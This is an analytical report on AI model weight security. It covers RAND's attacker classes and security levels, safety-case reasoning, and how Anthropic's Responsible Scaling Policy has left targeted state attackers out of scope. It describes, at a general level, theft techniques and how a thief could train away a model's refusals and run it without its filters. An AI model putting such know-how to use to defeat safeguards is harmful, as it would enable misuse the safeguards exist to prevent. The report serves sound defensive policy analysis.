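# Leaving state-level attackers out of claims about AI model weight security

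## What does it mean to say that model weights are secure, and against whom?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns from a very large body of text and other data during training, and they hold the model's abilities. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic usually keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access over the internet, so customers send in questions and receive only the answers. Weight security means preventing anyone but the company from getting a copy of the weights.

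Some developers publicly claim that their weight security should stop criminals, activists and other attackers of moderate means, but state openly that they do not claim it would stop a determined government. This is a bounded claim, meaning that it holds only for attackers up to a stated strength. Developers use security claims as part of a larger argument that a model is unlikely to lead to catastrophe, so the limit matters if that argument also depends on stopping stronger attackers.

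### What a thief gains

A developer normally trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, filters inputs and outputs, monitors for misuse, and bans accounts that break the rules. The filters, monitoring and bans run on the developer's servers, so a copy of the weights doesn't include them. The trained refusals are part of the weights, but anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals with further training.

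Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, that theft would give an attacker the "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse" the developer's work. They single out the weights mostly because a thief gets the product of an enormous amount of computing, data and research without paying for it. RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimated that running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. To run the model, the thief also needs computing power and knowledge of its architecture, the structure the weights fit into. The architecture is a much smaller secret than the weights, more employees have to know it, and an attacker might be able to work it out from the weights.

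A developer can patch its own product when someone finds a way around the filters, but it cannot patch or switch off a stolen copy on someone else's machines. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

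The size of model weights helps the defender. RAND assumed terabytes for the leading models of 2024, and moving that much data out of a building or across a network takes time and leaves traces. Most people who work with a model also never need to read the whole file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that the research ideas behind a model can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, whereas weights are too large to leak that way.

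### Naming the attacker

No one can make a computer system secure against everything, so the word "secure" has no definite meaning until the speaker names an attacker. A good password policy keeps out a hobbyist but doesn't stop an engineer who already has the password. Security specialists specify the attacker in a threat model, which describes what they want to protect, who might attack it, what resources those people have and which routes they might take. Two companies can truthfully say that their weights are secure and mean different things, because they started from different threat models.

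A firm that risks only its own money can reasonably pick its own threat model, but the theft of a frontier model, one at or near the limit of what AI can currently do, might harm people who had no part in that choice. This was one of RAND's main worries, and it argued that outsiders therefore need a common scale for comparing what companies promise. RAND defined five operational capacity classes, OC1 to OC5, which rank attacks by the people, time, money and starting position behind them. It also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which is meant to stop attacks in the class with the same number. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted both sets of definitions in 2026.

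| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No attack infrastructure, no access to the company | SL1 |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | SL2 |
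| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; the insider has significant access | SL3 |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and interception of communications | SL4 |
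| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access that took decades to build | SL5 |

The classes describe operations, and their names are only an intuitive guide. A capable hacker group that makes opportunistic attempts on thousands of companies is running an OC2 operation, even if it could do more by concentrating its effort. The same applies to governments. RAND estimated that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 operations a year at OC4, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations that matter most to the most capable states.

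A developer who claims protection against criminals and activists but leaves out determined states draws the line roughly between OC3 and OC4. The budget ceiling rises only tenfold at that step, compared with a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and again from OC4 to OC5. An OC4 operation differs from an OC3 one mainly in having ten times the people, including spies and burglars, and the help of a state that can tap communications and shield the operation's staff from the law.

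### Thirty-eight ways in

To find out what each class of attacker could do, Nevo and colleagues collected 38 attack vectors, distinct techniques that bring a thief closer to the weights, and sorted them into nine categories. Many are common in computer crime, such as breaking in through outdated software or tricking an employee into giving up a password. Others use a zero-day, a software flaw that the vendor does not yet know about. Side-channel attacks recover secrets from physical traces such as a machine's electromagnetic emissions. Some techniques have little to do with computers, such as bribing or blackmailing staff, getting an agent hired as an engineer, tampering with a supplier's equipment, or, in the extreme case, taking the building by force. Attackers have used the vast majority of these techniques against real systems.

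A strong defence against one technique does not make up for a weak defence against another. If a company encrypts its main store of weights perfectly but forgets a second copy on a poorly guarded server, a thief can take the second copy. A claim to be secure against OC3 therefore covers every route that a ten-person criminal team or a disgruntled employee could plausibly take, and it is false if any of those routes is open.

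The definitions of the security levels reflect how hard it is to promise security. RAND wrote that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the matching class of attackers, or most of that class's operations. The wording for SL5 is weaker, describing a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority state operations. A claim that a system meets one of these levels is therefore a claim about likelihood, even for the attackers it covers.

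RAND also drew up a benchmark for each level, a cumulative list of the measures it estimated to be the minimum. SL1 includes multifactor authentication and logs of who opened what. SL2 adds regular outside testing and a rule that weights stay on servers and off people's laptops. The SL2 benchmark does not address insiders, although RAND called them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 does address them. Staff can reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and the company runs a programme to detect disloyal employees. SL3 also requires two independent layers of defence, so that a single failure does not expose the weights. The number of layers rises to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

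A developer who says "we are at SL3" may mean that the measures on the list are in place, or that a crime syndicate would probably fail to steal the weights. RAND offered the lists as calibration and said they were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A company could implement every listed measure and still have a vulnerability specific to its own systems. This ambiguity matters when reading reports such as Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, which says two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that both companies were at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report.

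### How firm the levels are

The framework's scores are expert judgements. RAND interviewed 32 people: 14 worked at frontier AI companies, 6 were information security specialists in government national security posts, and the rest were security experts from industry, independent AI experts and specialists in insider threats. They rated how feasible each of the 38 techniques was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5, then saw the draft scores, debated them in workshops and proposed changes. Most commented on only a minority of the techniques. RAND described the final scores as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion and did not calculate them as averages.

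Each score stands for a range of probabilities. A 1 means up to a 20 per cent chance that a single operation succeeds with the technique, a 3 means 40 to 60 per cent, a 5 more than 80 per cent. The imagined target is an average technology company with SL1 protection, or one with the specific defence that the technique is meant to defeat. Success means getting a useful step closer to the weights, which may still be well short of a full theft. Some examples show how the classes differ:

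- Finding and using an individual zero-day scores 1 for amateurs, 4 for crime syndicates and 5 for both state classes.
- Bribery scores 4 for OC3 and OC4 alike.
- Getting an agent hired scores 1 for OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5.

RAND assigned each protective measure to the lowest security level whose matching attackers scored above 1 for the technique it protects against. Techniques that scored 1 for everyone up to OC3 therefore affected only SL4 and SL5. In its text, RAND counted eight techniques that were likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 and feasible for OC4 or OC5. The report's summary gives "about a dozen", and counting from the score table gives nine. These differences are small, but they suggest that the exercise has limited precision.

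A technique scored 1, or "infeasible", can still have up to a one in five chance of working. RAND noted that the odds of some success rise when many groups try. If ten operations each had an independent 20 per cent chance with a given technique, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. That figure is an upper illustration, because 20 per cent is the top of the range, real attempts are not independent, and a serious AI developer is a harder target than the average firm. Still, a technique that is unlikely to work for any one criminal group can be quite likely to work for one of them eventually.

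The experts agreed far more about weak attackers than about strong ones, with scores closer together for OC1 to OC3 than for OC4 and OC5. Opinions on defences against the strongest attackers ranged from thinking the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker in the world to thinking no system could ever present a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation. A developer that claims security only up to OC3 therefore draws the line, intentionally or not, at about the point where expert agreement weakens. Public evidence is also thinner beyond that point, because many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Anyone who reasons from known incidents will therefore underestimate what states can do.

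Scores like these also go out of date. One of the 38 techniques is distillation, which means training a new model on large numbers of answers from an existing one to copy part of its ability without obtaining the weights. In 2024 the experts gave it a 2 for OC3 and OC4 and a 3 for OC5, and RAND noted that the technique could change very rapidly. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three US security agencies warned that six China-based AI firms had run large-scale distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. The warning doesn't establish that the copies matched the originals, so it doesn't refute the 2024 scores, but it suggests that developers should recheck those scores before basing a current claim on them.

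The framework is still useful because it gives people who disagree about the numbers a shared way to say which attacker they have in mind. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their extension of it descriptive, meaning that it covers what protection somebody would need to secure a given asset against an adversary of a given capability. Both RAND reports leave it to the developer or policymaker to decide whether a particular model should be secured against a particular adversary.

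### Where security enters the argument for safety

That separate question depends on what could happen if the weights did leak. Safety engineers reason about this with a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. The practice developed in industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, when critics complained that following design rules did not push companies to examine the safety of whole systems. Reviewers of a safety case treat the system as unsafe until the developer has argued convincingly that it isn't.

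A safety case argues for a top claim, which states the outcome that the developer wants to establish. Sub-claims are supposed to add up to the top claim, and evidence such as test results supports each sub-claim. The developer also has to state the argument's scope, meaning the facts about the system and its use, and the assumptions, under which the argument holds. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, the top claim is that the system does not pose unacceptable risk, where unacceptable means a probability of at least one in ten million per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. They offer the example only as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound. Critics say that safety cases can create a false sense of assurance because good ones are so hard to write and review.

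Most AI developers who publish anything of this kind publish a safety framework, a company-wide policy that sets capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger protections). Buhl and colleagues say that a developer that has followed its own framework has not yet made a safety case, because it would still have to show why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable. Similarly, a developer that reports implementing the SL3 measures from a security benchmark has only described its process. It would still have to show why those measures support the safety case's top claim, which is about what will happen in the world.

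In their example, the developer argues that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. Weight security hardly matters to that argument as long as a thief could not make the model much more dangerous with further training, and the sketch includes a margin for some additional training. Once a model is capable enough to help cause serious harm, the developer has to argue instead that safeguards prevent it, and that argument depends on where the model is running. The example's scope specifies that users reach the model through the developer's own interface and that an AI assistant monitors activity and reports suspected violations to staff. Someone running a stolen copy would bypass both the interface and the monitoring. Refusals, filters and bans can therefore work perfectly in the product and still give no protection once someone else has the weights.

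So the argument needs a second leg. A bare version might run like this:

- Top claim: the risk that someone uses this model to cause a catastrophe is acceptably low.
- Sub-claim A: people who use the model through the developer's product cannot get that kind of help from it. The evidence is tests of the safeguards.
- Sub-claim B: nobody runs the model outside the developer's control. The evidence is the security measures, and attempts by hired experts to get past them.

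If A and B are both true, the top claim looks reasonable. But a developer who leaves state-level attackers out of its security claim is asserting only that nobody up to about OC3 will get the weights, which is narrower than B. A doesn't cover attackers above that level, because they would not be using the product.

If the security sub-claim leaves out state attackers, the top claim may depend heavily on what states would do with stolen weights. As an illustration, take the threshold of one in ten million per year from the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, and suppose that a state has a one in a hundred chance of stealing the weights in a given year. For the top claim to hold, the chance that such a theft leads to a catastrophe on the scale the claim covers would have to be below one in 100,000, even if every other risk were zero. That may be true, since states have reasons to be careful with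 dangerous tools, and some may gain few abilities from the model that they don't already have. But it depends on the conduct of governments and anyone they pass the weights to, and penetration tests of the developer's servers can't provide evidence about that.

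## Which developers and rules leave state attackers out, and in what words?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has openly left targeted state attacks out of its main weight security standard since October 2024. The exclusion appears in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework first published in September 2023 and revised eight times by July 2026. Anthropic (2026) lists the dated versions on a public page, so outsiders can trace how the set of attackers it promises to stop has changed.

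Other developers may exclude different attackers than Anthropic does. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the policy's 2026 rewrite, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the first version, but similar frameworks can start from different threat models. Anthropic's exclusions also don't show what the law requires. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company calls the policy voluntary and explains that it deals with specific legal definitions, such as those in California's SB 53, in separate compliance documents.

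### 2023: theft should cost a state something

Anthropic (2023) built version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Models that showed only early signs of dangerous abilities needed ASL-2 protections. Models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that had a low-level ability to operate autonomously, needed the stronger ASL-3 protections. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

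At ASL-2, Anthropic required security only against opportunistic attackers. At ASL-3, it promised that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights, and that advanced attackers such as states could not steal them "without significant expense". In an appendix, it described the same goal as "some defense against state-level attackers".

Anthropic's 2023 claim therefore covered states, but only weakly. Anthropic promised only that theft would be expensive, and did not say how much expense would count as significant. RAND's class for standard state operations, OC4, allows a budget of up to $10 million. If a state had spent that much and stolen the weights, the promise would arguably still have held.

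Anthropic also narrowed the non-state category in a footnote, which included hacker groups, terrorist groups and industrial spies but left out about ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state. It said it expected AI to raise the risk from other non-state attackers first, and that it would consider at higher levels how to avoid making the excluded groups, and states themselves, more destructive. For ASL-4, it sketched security that would make theft "prohibitively costly for state-level actors", but called the sketch a guess.

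### 2024 and 2025: two lists of attackers

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 15 October 2024, replaced the promise about expense with two lists. The ASL-3 Security Standard now aimed to make the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and the lists spelled out which attackers counted. Anthropic put these in scope:

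- hacktivists, criminal hacker groups and organised cybercrime groups
- terrorist organisations
- corporate espionage teams
- its own employees, apart from some insiders whom it excluded in a footnote
- state-sponsored programmes that use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques", which it glossed as "not novel attack chains"

It put these out of scope:

- "state-sponsored programs that specifically target us", for example through novel attack chains or by compromising an insider
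- about ten non-state actors "with state-level resourcing or backing" that can develop novel attack chains using zero-day flaws

An attack chain is a series of steps, each of which makes the next possible. A novel chain is one that defenders haven't seen before.

Anthropic's lists sort state attackers by the kind of attack. A government agency that sends the same fraudulent email to thousands of firms is in scope, but not once it singles out Anthropic. This resembles RAND's approach of classifying operations and treating the names of the classes as a rough guide. Anthropic judged the ten or so non-state groups by their resources and skill instead. Read literally, the lists put a careless mass attack by one of those groups out of scope, while the same attack by a government is in scope.

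Some attacks fit neither list. For example, a state that used a zero-day flaw against thousands of companies at once would be using a novel technique without specifically targeting Anthropic. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept both lists. Under that version, the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decides how to resolve unintended ambiguities until the company can clarify the text.

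Anthropic also described the same standard more loosely elsewhere in version 2.2. In the summary, the goal is to be "highly protected against non-state attackers", and the table of capability thresholds refers to theft by "non-state adversaries". Neither phrase mentions the ten excluded groups, the excluded insiders or the state campaigns that are in scope. Someone who read only the summary would wrongly think that the claim covered every criminal group and excluded all state activity.

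#### A clarification or a retreat?

Anthropic said in its changelog that version 2.0 had "clarified" which actors were in and out of scope. This is partly right, because the ten non-state groups were already outside the non-state category in 2023, and Anthropic had already left stronger measures against states to higher levels. But Anthropic also removed from the ASL-3 security section the promise that states would face significant expense, which had been a weak claim about targeted state operations, and left no claim in its place.

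Anthropic's defences did not have to get weaker as a result, since measures that stop organised criminals also make theft harder for states. The non-binding security plans that Anthropic published on the day version 2.0 took effect included requiring more than one person to authorise access to the weights, planting fake model weights to catch intruders, and sweeping offices for surveillance equipment. The company also planned to build a security team with expertise in defending against advanced persistent threats, the industry's term for skilled, long-running intruders, many of them state teams. These plans are consistent with Anthropic wanting to make theft by states harder without promising to prevent it.

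In 2024, Version 2.0 also removed the commitment to protect against distillation from the ASL-2 standard. Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would extend its ASL-2 monitoring to catch people who used large numbers of prompts to extract details of a model, for example through distillation. It explained the removal by saying that models at that level had not yet reached potentially harmful thresholds, but added that distillation remained a concern for more capable models. A claim about stolen weights would not cover distillation anyway.

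#### A test without a pass mark

Anthropic's stated reason for leaving out both targeted state programmes and the ten non-state groups was that further testing "should confirm" that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". The exclusion therefore depended on a result that Anthropic expected but did not yet have.

In October 2024, the test also lacked a pass mark. Anthropic promised that before deploying any model that needed ASL-3 protections, it would check the model against the thresholds for ASL-4, the next level up. But it was still working out what those thresholds were. Version 2.1, which took effect on 31 March 2025, supplied them:

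- **CBRN-4** is the ability to substantially improve the chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons development of "moderately resourced state programs". Anthropic expected a model with this ability to need ASL-4 security.
- **AI R&D-5** is the ability to dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic's yardstick was effective training compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better methods. It estimated that this had grown about 35-fold in an average year between 2018 and early 2024, and the threshold was growth of roughly a thousandfold in one year. Anthropic said that a model with this ability would need at least ASL-4 security, which it described as protection against weight theft by "state-level adversaries".

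From March 2025, Anthropic had a rule for when targeted state attackers would come into scope. It had not published what ASL-4 security would involve, but said it planned to do so in a later update.

Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, also excluded every "sophisticated" insider, meaning anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. RAND's OC3 class includes an insider with significant access, so from then on Anthropic claimed less than full protection against OC3 under ASL-3. Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards that same month.

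### 2026: the lists disappear

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite that removed the two lists of attackers. Its main table lists dangerous levels of capability, Anthropic's own plan for each, and what it recommends every frontier developer do.

In an appendix to version 3.4, Anthropic explained that lists of required controls had proved "overly rigid" for future levels of capability. It now prefers to say what sort of argument a developer should make "and what sorts of actors it should address". This explains why Anthropic dropped the lists of controls, but not why the policy no longer lists the actors that Anthropic's own security is meant to stop.

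The new table names attackers mostly in its column of industry-wide recommendations. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, the table says a developer should argue that theft would not make a catastrophe caused by "individual users and relatively small teams" significantly more likely. It recommends precautions against opportunistic theft, a weaker standard than the 2024 list, which included organised cybercrime groups and corporate spies. Anthropic's own plan for these models is stronger because it promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections.

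In the next row, on new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's plan is weaker than its recommendation. It recommends that developers be able to withstand even well-resourced attackers, which probably means roughly RAND's SL4. Anthropic itself promises protections "at least as strong as" ASL-3, applied to more uses of the model, and says it will share specific threats and policy ideas with policymakers. Under version 2.2, it expected the closest equivalent threshold, CBRN-4, to require ASL-4 security.

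Anthropic has also changed its description of the people such a model might help. In 2025, it referred to moderately resourced state programmes. In version 3.0, the example was "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Since a revision in May 2026, the threshold has referred to a "well-resourced team", such as a programme with millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from top universities. That description could fit a state or private programme, but Anthropic no longer names states in this row.

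States still appear in the row on automated research, which covers AI that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI itself. Developers of such AI should argue that theft would not make catastrophe significantly more likely, even for users "backed by top-tier states". Anthropic's own plan doesn't include this promise, but it does commit the company to ambitious research projects on security against "the world's best-resourced attackers". Anthropic said it had launched these projects by April 2026.

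Anthropic explained the split between recommendations and plans as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic had already written in a footnote to version 2.2 that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections.

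Under version 3.4, the recommendations can still become binding on Anthropic, depending on what other companies do. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model that passes the automated AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument along the lines of its recommendations and delay development as needed. It will do this only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show they have contained the risk, it promises to match or exceed their overall protection.

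The 2026 policy also adds a new reason to leave an attacker out of the threat model. Under it, developers should set their security against the strongest plausible attackers that are "not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime", and developers that have joined such a regime need not treat each other as threats to their weights. In 2024, Anthropic excluded attackers because it expected the model to add little to their abilities. Under the 2026 policy, an actor able to steal the weights could be left out because it had accepted rules.

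The table below sets the versions side by side.

| Policy version | Date in force | Attackers covered | Attackers excluded | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Non-state attackers; states only in that theft must cost them "significant expense" | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing | AI would probably raise the risk from other non-state attackers first |
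| Version 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Criminals, hacktivists, terrorists, corporate spies, most insiders, untargeted state campaigns | Targeted state programmes; about ten non-state groups; highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state | For states and the ten groups, testing should confirm that the model adds little to their ability to do harm |
| Version 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | As in 2.0, but only insiders without access to systems that process weights | As in 2.0, plus all insiders who have or can request that access | As in 2.0; for insiders, that few employees could steal the weights and that mass misuse would more likely come through a jailbreak |
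| Version 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No list; Anthropic's plan is to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | No list; industry-wide recommendations add states only at the automated research threshold | One company cannot commit alone to the industry-wide standard |
| Version 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | As in 3.0 | As in 3.0 | As in 3.0; lists of controls are too rigid for future models |

(A jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests that gets a model to ignore its safeguards.)

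### Exclusion and silence

In versions 2.0 and 2.2, Anthropic named state attackers, said that the standard did not cover them and gave a reason that outsiders could dispute. It also said that it was highly protected from organised crime groups, and a theft by such a group would have been strong evidence against that claim.

Anthropic's current plan for its existing models lists filters, access controls, outside testing and "a number of noteworthy security controls", but doesn't say whom the security controls should stop. The 2025 scope probably still applies, because Anthropic still uses the ASL labels for protections already in place and promises to keep those protections at least as strong. The omission doesn't mean that Anthropic now claims to stop states or has given up on stopping crime syndicates. But the scope has to be inferred, and a reader who started with the 2026 policy would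 not learn from it that ASL-3 excludes targeted state attacks.

Since version 3.0, Anthropic has committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must describe the security measures in place and estimate the risk that remains despite them, so the reports are the natural place to state which attackers the company currently does and doesn't expect to stop. The February 2026 report has an appendix on model weight security, with an overview and a description of notable controls. The next report came out on 14 August 2026 and ran to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

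Anthropic allows itself to redact information in these reports that someone could exploit to cause harm, so the public may not see some details of its defences. Version 3.4 requires the company to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to justify it briefly. An outside reviewer must see the redacted material if the report is significantly redacted and covers a model past the automated research threshold, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, asks for a review. Otherwise, outsiders depend on what Anthropic chooses to publish and on any concerns raised by employees who see the full text.

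In 2023, Anthropic tied protection against states partly to a model's hacking ability. Cyberattacks were among the misuse risks that could bring a model up to ASL-3, where theft had to be significantly expensive for a state. The sketch of ASL-4, which had stronger protection against states, gave cyberattacks as an example of an area where AI might become the main source of national security risk. Later versions dropped this link. By version 2.2, cyber operations were on a separate list of abilities that needed further study and had no threshold, and version 3.4 has no row for them. rud.is' commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the report has no separate chapter or risk rating for offensive cyber ability, even though that subject drove more of the changes than any other, including changes to the appendix on weight security. Under the current policy, a model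 could become much more useful to a state's hackers without crossing any threshold that would bring those hackers into scope.

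## Why do developers say the exclusion is reasonable?

Developers give four reasons for leaving determined states out of a weight security claim: a state would gain little from the theft, no single company could prevent it, a company that bore the cost alone would fall behind careless rivals, and defending against foreign governments is a government's job. Only the first, if true, would mean the excluded risk is small. The other three explain why a developer doesn't remove the risk, and they could all be correct even if the risk is large.

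### A state would gain little from the theft

In version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2024) required the ASL-3 Security Standard for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It worried that such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to cause such damage, and saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve accordingly.

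A government with a weapons programme can already cause that kind of damage. It has scientists, laboratories, money and the legal power to buy materials that a private group could not buy unnoticed, so a model that can coach a beginner adds little. Security budgets are also limited, and a company might do more good by making sure a terrorist group can't steal the model than by slightly delaying a spy agency whose government doesn't need it. In version 2.2, Anthropic called the general principle proportionality, which meant keeping the strictest safeguards for the models that pose the greatest risk.

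The argument is about uplift, the amount a model adds to what an actor could already do. For any one state, the risk that weight theft adds in a year is roughly:

chance of theft × (chance that the state causes a catastrophe with the weights − chance that it does so without them)

If the difference in brackets is zero, theft adds no risk, however easy it is. But the difference has to be very close to zero. Suppose a state has a 10 per cent chance of stealing the weights in a given year and a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe without them. If having the weights raises the chance of a catastrophe to 0.12 per cent, the theft adds a risk of one in 50,000 per year. That is 200 times the limit of one in ten million in the illustrative safety case by Buhl and colleagues. These probabilities are invented, but they show why it is not enough to argue that states can already do this. A state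 may still become more likely to do something it can already do, or do it on a larger scale, when it becomes easier.

The argument works best for the most powerful states, because the governments most able to steal a model are often the ones that need it least. But a government could have excellent hackers and a weak biology programme. Anthropic recognised in 2025 that a better model could help some states, and set its CBRN-4 threshold at substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes. It also never applied the argument to every kind of ability. Even in 2024, it expected to need security against states for models that could dramatically speed up AI research.

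#### What the promised testing could confirm

The exclusion in version 2.0 depended on test results that Anthropic did not yet have. The company said it expected its follow-up capability assessment, which checks the model against the next thresholds, to show that the model gave the excluded groups no meaningful help in doing harm.

Anthropic described the procedure more fully in version 2.2. The check had four parts:

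- a map of the most likely and most serious ways in which someone could misuse the model
- tests designed to show that the model lacked the necessary skills
- a serious attempt to draw out the model's full ability, using versions without refusal training and the kinds of tools and further training that a realistic attacker would have
- informal forecasts of how much better the results might get before the next round of tests

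Anthropic told its testers to assume that the weights could be stolen, so the procedure was relevant to what a thief could do. But passing it would not have shown that the whole sentence was true. The CBRN-4 threshold concerned "substantial" help to weapons programmes, and a model could give a state meaningful help without giving it substantial help. The sentence also covered harms outside the thresholds, which dealt only with weapons of mass destruction and AI research. A stolen model could also help a state's hackers. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released.

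The procedure also had a limit that matters specifically for states. Anthropic asked whether a model might reach a threshold through "widely accessible" improvements made after its initial training, which it defined in a footnote as techniques that a moderately resourced group could use without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. A state weapons programme could have both, and might train a stolen model on its own classified results. Anthropic said it left some headroom in case a thief improved the model, but that the effect was very difficult to estimate.

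Anthropic did carry out and publish part of this work. When it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced that it had ruled out the need for ASL-4. It also publishes tests comparing each major model's capabilities with its thresholds in system cards, the technical documents that accompany those models. But it does not appear to have published a test of the narrower statement in its policy that targeted state programmes and the ten groups would gain nothing meaningful. Version 3.0 of the policy later dropped that statement, along with the lists of attackers.

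#### What Anthropic found in June 2026

The closest thing to a published answer appeared four months later, and it went against the 2024 expectation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two configurations of the same model weights. Fable 5 is the public version. Its classifiers, which are separate programs that detect dangerous requests, route risky questions in biology and cybersecurity to a weaker model. Anthropic lifts some of those safeguards in Mythos 5 and gives it only to a few vetted partners. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the classifiers.

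Anthropic tested Mythos 5 against a threshold it calls CB-2. A model crosses CB-2 if it can stand in for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It expected Mythos 5 to be able to speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new biological weapons and to materially raise their chances of success. In the executive summary, it wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

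The strongest piece of evidence came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with a specialist in using AI models, and each pair had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility, which suggests that Mythos 5 made up for the generalists' lack of specialist knowledge. Independent graders estimated that the work would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI. But there were only six pairs, and all of them used the model, so the exercise didn't measure the time saved.

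Anthropic also ran trials on harmful scenarios. In one, seven chemists with doctorates who used the model had a significant advantage over three who had only the internet. In another, five teams of three planned a catastrophic biological scenario. The teams reported moderate to high help from the model with most steps, but reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. The testers found that the model rarely produced new ideas, sometimes continued with a plan after detecting a flaw in it, and made errors that only an expert would catch. Anthropic could not build the designs to see whether they worked.

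These limitations do not support leaving states out. Anthropic's chemistry testers found that the model provided more capability to users who had more expertise and used it more skilfully, and the company expected large productivity gains "even (or perhaps especially)" for experts in biology. The argument about small gains depends on the opposite being true, that a model helps experts less than beginners because experts already know most of what it can tell them. People with a background in the subject can spot the model's errors and pick out its few good ideas, while beginners are more likely to follow a flawed plan to its end. A state programme can hire many people with that background.

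Anthropic said that a highly sophisticated, well-resourced state attacker that tried hard could have "a significant chance" of getting access to the model's unprotected biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. It thought the danger was limited because it did not believe such attackers were prioritising these attempts, and it did not think the risk of access was higher than for other models on the market. The first reason is a judgement about the priorities of foreign governments, which can change quickly and which outsiders cannot check from the system card. The second compares the chances of access but leaves out what a thief would gain. If two models are equally easy to steal, stealing the more capable one does more damage, and Anthropic described Mythos 5 as the most capable model it had ever trained.

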